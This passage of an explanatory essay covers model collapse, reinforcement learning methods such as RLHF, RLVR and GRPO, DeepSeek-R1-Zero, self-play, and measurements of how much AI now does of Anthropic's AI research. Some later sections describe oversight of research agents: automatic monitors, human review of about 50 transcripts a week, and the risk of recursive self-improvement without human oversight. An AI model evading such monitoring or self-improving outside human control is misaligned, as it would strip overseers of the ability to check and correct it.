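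SynPro ran for three rounds, and its results support keeping old data even when models wrote it. With the 400-million-weight model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap when it kept the earlier rewrites and 57% when it discarded them in each round. The rewrites also stayed close to the originals in subject. When Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning, 99% of the rewrites fell into the same group as their source, compared with 42% of those from a rewriting model without the special training.

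The unprompted experiments with Qwen are also compatible with collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that most collapse studies run for many generations or replace the original data, whereas they briefly and gently trained a model that was already pretrained. Some of their gains still faded, and similar training at a higher learning rate eventually harmed Pythia-1B.

Collapse is therefore a real danger of one particular procedure, and no leading developer is known to follow it. A slower collapse is harder to rule out, because companies train new models partly on the output of older ones, and new web pages increasingly contain unlabelled AI-written text. Even SynPro's faithful rewrites were slightly more predictable than the human originals. The published experiments covered too few generations, and used models too small, to show whether text would keep getting more predictable over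 a decade of releases.

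## Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own scored attempts, so people often describe this as a model teaching itself. Whether they are right depends largely on who supplies the tasks and the scores.

### Where the score comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its scores from people's preferences, in three steps:

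1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a number that reflects how much people would like it. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two numbers. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.
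3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software shifts the chatbot's weights towards the high-scoring ones.

The reward model can score far more answers than people could, but it only approximates what they like. If training goes on too long, the chatbot's scores can keep rising for reasons no person would endorse. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into this problem with its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

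With AI feedback, a model replaces the person in the first step. In 2022 Anthropic published an early version, Constitutional AI, in which the judging model followed a written list of principles. DeepSeek used its earlier V3 model to compare answers for R1's training. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a model may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000. People still wrote the instructions for judging how helpful, relevant and concise the answers were.

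Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of a reward model. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that this suits maths and code, where answers are right or wrong, better than matters of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a program can also check simulator results and whether a proof is valid.

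### One step of training

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at a problem with each other. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two of them reach the right answer. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

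- Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

The training software then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt had succeeded, its number would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly.

Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Training favors useful steps over accidental ones only across many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much a single update can change any token's probability.

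When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every attempt gets a score of 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward then contributes nothing to the update, so the model doesn't learn to avoid what it tried. The reward also contributes nothing when all eight attempts succeed, because every reward again equals the mean.

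Hard problems can therefore waste a lot of computation. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has a 98% chance of containing no success. Someone has to find problems that the model solves only some of the time, and pretraining has to make the model good enough for such problems to exist.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before making R1, DeepSeek tested this method by itself. It created R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, with GRPO, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer as instructed.

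On AIME 2024, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The last two scores were well above the average for human competitors. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to go back over its steps, often after writing "wait". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company believes the model learned these strategies rather than following ones people had prescribed.

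That is probably true of the reinforcement learning stage, but the base model may already have seen similar reasoning. DeepSeek pretrained it on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but its researchers found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Staff also intervened after 8,200 training steps by doubling the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and the model's score jumped.

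People also supplied the questions and ways to check the answers. DeepSeek's collection for its R1 models included 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Programs generated some of the puzzles, but most of the collection came from exams, contests and websites. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

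R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek did more work to produce R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, another model imitated their examples, and people checked the results. Training on this material at first cut the AIME score to 59.0%. Further training raised it to 79.8%, hardly better than R1-Zero's score. The score on ArenaHard, a test of general chatbot answers, rose much more, from 53.6% to 92.3%. Most of the extra human effort therefore seems to have gone into making the model pleasant to use.

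### Who supplies the problems

RLVR removes the need for people to judge answers during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RLVR as "dispensing with the need for human feedback", but people still have to build the tasks, and most office tasks, unlike exam questions, don't come with answers.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies sell reinforcement learning environments, which combine a task, the tools to do it and a scoring rule. (The Patel cited here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Some of these companies hire developers to copy the interfaces of websites such as DoorDash, so that agents can practise ordering food. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

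To train models on professional work, AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and financiers through contracting firms. These experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions and decide what should earn a reward. If the answer is a document rather than a number, they may write a rubric listing what a good answer would contain. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most rubrics, though some companies were trying to get models to write them.

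Coding tasks need less new human work because programmers have already done much of it for other reasons. SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, began with 450,000 changes that programmers had made to open-source software. For each suitable change, a language model worked out how to install the program as it was before the change. An automatic check kept the task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the number of changes at the start.

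Another project, SWE-smith, has a model plant bugs in working software and keeps those that make an existing test fail. The model invents the problem, and tests that people had already written show whether it has been solved. Such methods reduce the human work needed for each new task, but they depend on existing good software and tests.

### Models that set their own problems

Programs have learned board games from their own play for decades. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described a draughts program that did so, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached a very high standard at backgammon. In 2017, Google's DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games to study. Within 24 hours of training for each game, it beat a champion program in that game.

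AlphaZero started by playing almost at random. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves were promising and who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner then made the next search better.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner and neither side loses every game. The rules decide who has won. Most uses of language have no equivalent opponent or rules for winning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) add in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves. A model that started from random weights would almost never earn a reward, so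 it has to start from pretraining. The disadvantage is that it then mostly tries outputs that pretraining has made likely.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted self-play to computer code. One model both sets the problems and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output from a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to get the right answer, so nobody has to supply one.

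The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a share r of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − r, except that the reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The reward is therefore 0.75 for a problem it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it solves in six. This favours problems the model can solve but rarely does. The only example the researchers gave it was a program that returns its input unchanged.

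The researchers applied the method to a 7-billion-weight coding model from the Qwen family. The model practised only on code, but its average on six maths tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Its average on three coding tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. The combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. On maths alone, however, three models that had practised on curated maths problems did better, and the best of them averaged 45.8%.

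The gains also depended on the starting model. An 8-billion-weight Llama model improved by only 3.2 points overall, compared with 10.2 for the Qwen model. "Zero data" describes only the practice problems, since both models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three types of problem, wrote the prompts and reward formulas, and blocked programs that could damage the computer. The Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that alarmed them.

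In 2026 Cowsik and colleagues removed the pretraining too, using self-play to train two models that began with random weights. Their system is the closest of these to AlphaZero, and its reward measures the learner's progress more directly than a success rate does. But the models were tiny and learned general patterns rather than facts. Absolute Zero produced a more useful model because it started with one that was already capable from pretraining on human writing.

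### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail score contains very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord explores the consequences in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). If a model succeeds with probability p, learning the result of one attempt provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, an average of one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits, because it almost always fails, as expected.

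Ord estimates that each token in pretraining offers the model about three bits of information for most of the training period. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single score, so it receives no more than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the limit is a hundred times lower. Ord concludes that, for the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining.

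R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points with little information about which answers were correct. Its 5.3 million attempts provided at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. He points out that DeepMind had an agent that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining improves a model at thousands of things its developers never thought about, whereas reinforcement learning may improve it mainly at the tasks they chose. If so, a higher score on a coding test is weaker evidence of general progress than it was at the time of GPT-3.

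Ord himself raises several objections to the argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and models may learn much less than that in pretraining. Much of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment, is also nearly useless, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

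In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Dwarkesh Patel argues that learning little from each attempt may be an advantage. He says reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as it needs to succeed, so it is less likely to overwrite what the model already knows. This is plausible, since ordinary fine-tuning also teaches the model incidental details of its examples.

The update also depends on the attempts themselves, not just their scores. When a score marks an attempt as correct, training reinforces thousands of tokens of reasoning that the model produced from knowledge it already had. A few bits of information from the scores can be enough to choose between two well-developed habits, such as guessing an answer and working it out, but they couldn't teach the model a new body of facts.

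### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero may therefore have improved mainly by becoming more consistent at something its base model could already do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If training raises the 5% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@100 hardly changes. A large rise in pass@100 would mean that the model could solve problems it had rarely solved even in 100 tries before training.

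Yue and colleagues made this comparison for several families of open models, on maths, code and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on those problems as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

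On 821 similar problems that the model had not practised, training raised the share it solved in one try from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 tries from 69.1% to 63.9%. The model had become more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems than its base model. In another test, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while its base model solved those 19 and four others.

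A model can sometimes guess the right answer to a maths problem, especially with hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid steps. They got similar results on code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. However, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, a process called distillation, did better than its base model at every number of tries because it had learned methods from outside.

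These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers replied with ProRL, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed however many tries it got. The starting model had already learned DeepSeek-R1's reasoning through distillation, but the gains beyond that came from the longer training.

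Cai and colleagues found a more efficient way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They gave each model 256 tries at each practice problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of those problems, and the researchers trained the model on these before running ordinary GRPO. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved in 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points. GRPO without the teacher's solutions or the problem selection lowered it by 0.5 points. The models therefore needed outside help to gain the extra ability, though only about 60 worked solutions each.

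*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes instead that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making simpler ones more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000, so it would almost always fail even with 256 tries. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. A pass@256 test would show a new ability, although only the reliability of the steps has changed.

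Real errors aren't independent in this way, but the example shows that the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The difference between adding ability and adding reliability is fairly clear on short problems, but on long ones, making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the specific choices that reinforcement learning changes. They generated answers with a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but substituted the choice of a GRPO-trained version wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone averaged 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The combination averaged 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain from training.

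Part of the improvement came from the opening word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. This opening probably leads the model into a more careful style of reasoning that it learned in pretraining. The later replacements mattered more, and Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce their effect by inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules.

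The base model could evidently write most of a good solution, but the trained model's contribution still mattered. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% comes to roughly 250 decisions in each. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding that training narrows the range of solutions a model tries, and suggests that the narrowing is a side effect that better methods could reduce.

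### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise scores even when the rewards are meaningless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues think this is partly due to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Random rewards should push each habit up as often as down, but clipping doesn't restrict all tokens equally. If no update can raise a token's probability by more than a fifth, a token with a 90% probability can never reach the limit, because it would pass 100% first, while a token with a 1% probability reaches it at 1.2%. Over many updates, this favours habits the model already has. Qwen often reasoned by writing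 code that it didn't run, which worked well for maths. Random rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models had no such helpful habit and often gained nothing.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, cites an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it fill in the rest. It correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that this fully explains the results, because its experiments with random rewards used training data not listed among Qwen's sources.

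Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many studies of this kind understate how good the model was before training. If a few worked examples in the prompt would have raised the score as much, the training may have taught the model little more than how to format its answers.

A more recent experiment makes it less likely that memorised test questions are the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before each string, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The training gave the model no maths problems and no information about which answers were right, so it must already have had the ability. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

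Correct rewards still raised scores more than random ones in Shao and colleagues' experiment, but these results show that a rise in a test score is poor evidence of what a model learned from its rewards. A convincing study would include a version trained on random rewards, use more than one family of models, and test them on problems written after their training data was collected. R1-Zero's 62-point gain was reported without a random-reward comparison, so some of it may also have come from habits that any similar training would have strengthened.

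### What the proofs of 2026 add

The strongest argument that AI systems trained on human text can go beyond what people have already worked out comes from mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel described an AI system solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades, so the system can't have been repeating a solution from its training data.

It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. The leading models also had far larger pretraining runs than the models in the experiments above, and they use harnesses that let them take notes, run programs and check their work. In 88 hours, a system can also try and abandon many approaches. Any of these could explain the result, and no developer is known to have tested the base model with the same harness and amount of computation.

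Pass@k is also little help with a problem this hard. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of tries, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution. If training raised a base model's chance of finding a proof from one in a trillion to one in ten, someone could still call that an improvement in reliability, but to a mathematician waiting for the proof it would be a new ability.

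Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of training. DeepSeek left proofs out of its questions in 2025 because it couldn't check them easily, but when a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. The model can then practise on as many theorems as its developers can state. The proofs of 2026 show how far AI can go when its work can be checked this way, but they are much weaker evidence of what it can do in work that can't, such as running a business.

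## AI systems doing the work of AI research

Software can check much of the work of AI research, as it can check a formal proof. For example, it can test whether a change makes a training program run faster or whether a fix stops a crash. Partly for this reason, AI companies now give their models a large share of the work of building the next ones.

A model can do AI research without learning anything from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days. The work did not change Claude's weights,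 and any benefit went to the models those jobs were training.

Models also write training software, run experiments, produce training data and help build the environments in which later models practise. This work changes the code and data behind later models, whereas the Qwen model described earlier edited its own weights. People still decide what to train and what to release. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says it has not reached that point and might never reach it.

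### What it means for Claude to lead

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, including the 26% it led. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) describes collaborating as doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

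The share that Claude led was below 1% in February. From March to August, the monthly figures were 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy).

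Having Claude grade Claude's contribution is a weakness, so Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. According to Globaia, the two sets of ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time. The index is therefore better at showing a large change over six months than at distinguishing 26% from, say, 22%.

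It also measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. A sample from July will include jobs that nobody would have bothered with before Claude could do them, and these could raise Claude's share without speeding up development of the next model.

Epoch AI's map divides the work at leading AI companies into 62 tasks. According to the map, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People still choose what to work on, divide up computing power and decide what to release, and AI only helps them think.

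In some places, humans now review little of the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and human reviewers saw about 50 of those.

### Experiments with automated researchers

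Anthropic tests each new Claude model on one part of AI research. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

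These multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between models is still fair because they all started with the same code. But people set the goal and the measure of success, so the test doesn't show whether the models can judge what is worth trying.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents had more freedom: they proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own score, and the best was the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between those scores, while the agents closed 97%. If the two scores had been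 60% and 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents worked about ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

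Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments from research sessions in which the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5 in 51% of cases and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude is getting better at avoiding people's mistakes, but these results are far from showing that its judgement is better than theirs.

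### From more code to more research

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share is a poor measure of speed. A team that has always written 1,000 lines a day could have Claude write 800 of them, an 80% share, without increasing its output.

Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Some of the code was also for work that no one would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years.

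Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, worked out in July 2026 what eight times as much code would imply for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model called Cobb–Douglas, their output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help at all with reading, planning or interpreting results.

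Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 under most assumptions about how easily code can replace other research work. If extra code is of little use because the rest of the work can't keep up, Kwa argues, researchers would have moved their time to the rest of the work. To produce eight times as much code in the little time left for coding, they would have to be coding more than 20 times as fast, and the hours saved would still make them much more productive. If code can easily replace other work, they would instead spend nearly all their time coding, and a coding speed-up of four or five times would explain the eightfold increase. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code.

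The estimate is more sensitive to how much time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half because most people he asked found that reasonable, but he acknowledges substantial uncertainty. If researchers spent a third of their time coding, the same formula gives 2, and if they spent a quarter, it gives about 1.7.

Kwa also considers reasons the new code may be less valuable than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 lowers the estimate to about 2. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy or enjoyable. At METR, for example, people have built elaborate displays of how a project's tasks depend on each other, which they would never have written by hand. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents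 alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but notes that others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

Some of the scepticism comes from experience. A reader who commented on Kwa's note said that AI let their team test more product ideas but that they found good ones about as often as before. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models do speed developers up, but METR could no longer measure this well with a randomised trial because many developers didn't want to work without AI. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, but the company assumed the true figure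 was somewhat lower.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Even if each researcher's output really doubled, the pace of AI progress would not. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the whole, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half the time on a fixed project, doing it instantly would only make the project twice as fast. Kwa's figure can be higher because researchers can switch to projects that need more code. Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so the company has added an automatic Claude reviewer. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

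Computing power is a harder limit, since a researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to wait for chips to test them. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much with the same computing power, progress is 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

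No one knows the right exponents for converting productivity gains into overall pace. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejected this and guessed that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double the pace. The same survey result can look reassuring or alarming, depending on which conversion the reader accepts.

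### Has research at Anthropic doubled in speed?

Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" as a warning threshold. In April 2026, the company said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In its August Risk Report, it still said that research was not moving twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By 2 November, the company was warning in its amended share prospectus that "we may imminently meet" the definition, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

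METR based its view on an 11-week investigation, which Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Between August and October, a small team examined Anthropic's test scores, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

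The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. The 80% figure is METR's tentative judgement. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

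Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, a stronger claim than METR's official wording. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Three months earlier, even the group's most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4% chance of such a fast pace by now. But the estimate takes both inputs from METR, so it isn't independent evidence that the speed-up is real.

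### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which has urged other developers to publish similar ones. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have released a comparable index of how much of its research is done by AI, or to have let outsiders investigate in the same depth how much AI speeds up that research.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a history of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the equivalent data for Anthropic. These data show how quickly the models improved, but the improvement could have come from research by AI systems, research by people, or more chips.

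The other companies seem to expect something similar. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote about the dangers of recursive self-improvement in December 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced a joint statement, signed by people from Google and OpenAI, which said the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".

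### Whether the loop will close

Anthropic argues that Claude could automate much of AI research even if it never learns to choose good problems. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If people did only the small remaining share, each could direct far more research.

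According to the same essay, the trend could stall because more data and computing power may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips or electricity could run short. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life".

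Anthropic is nevertheless planning for more automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making "closing the loop" its core business plan. Kaplan wrote in December that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic can follow that plan and meet Kaplan's condition only if people can still oversee the work once AI does most of it. A reviewer who sees 50 transcripts a week already relies heavily on automatic monitors to pick the right ones.

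The evidence so far doesn't show that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Better models may have sped up research once, to about twice its old pace, or each improvement may be making the next one come sooner. The AI Futures Project's model gives about two years' worth of progress at the old pace in 2027 in the first case and four to five years' worth in the second, and METR's data fit both.

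## How much of recent progress each source accounts for

METR credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Three weeks later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) put AI's share below 50% and credited part of the speed-up to the extra chips Anthropic bought for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and research computing doubles the pace of progress, and labour accounts for 55% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale. But when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Anthropic might not have bought the extra chips without AI, so they could reasonably be counted either as part of AI's contribution or separately.

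The share of a model's improvement credited to data it generated depends on what people count and the order in which they count it.

### Why the order matters

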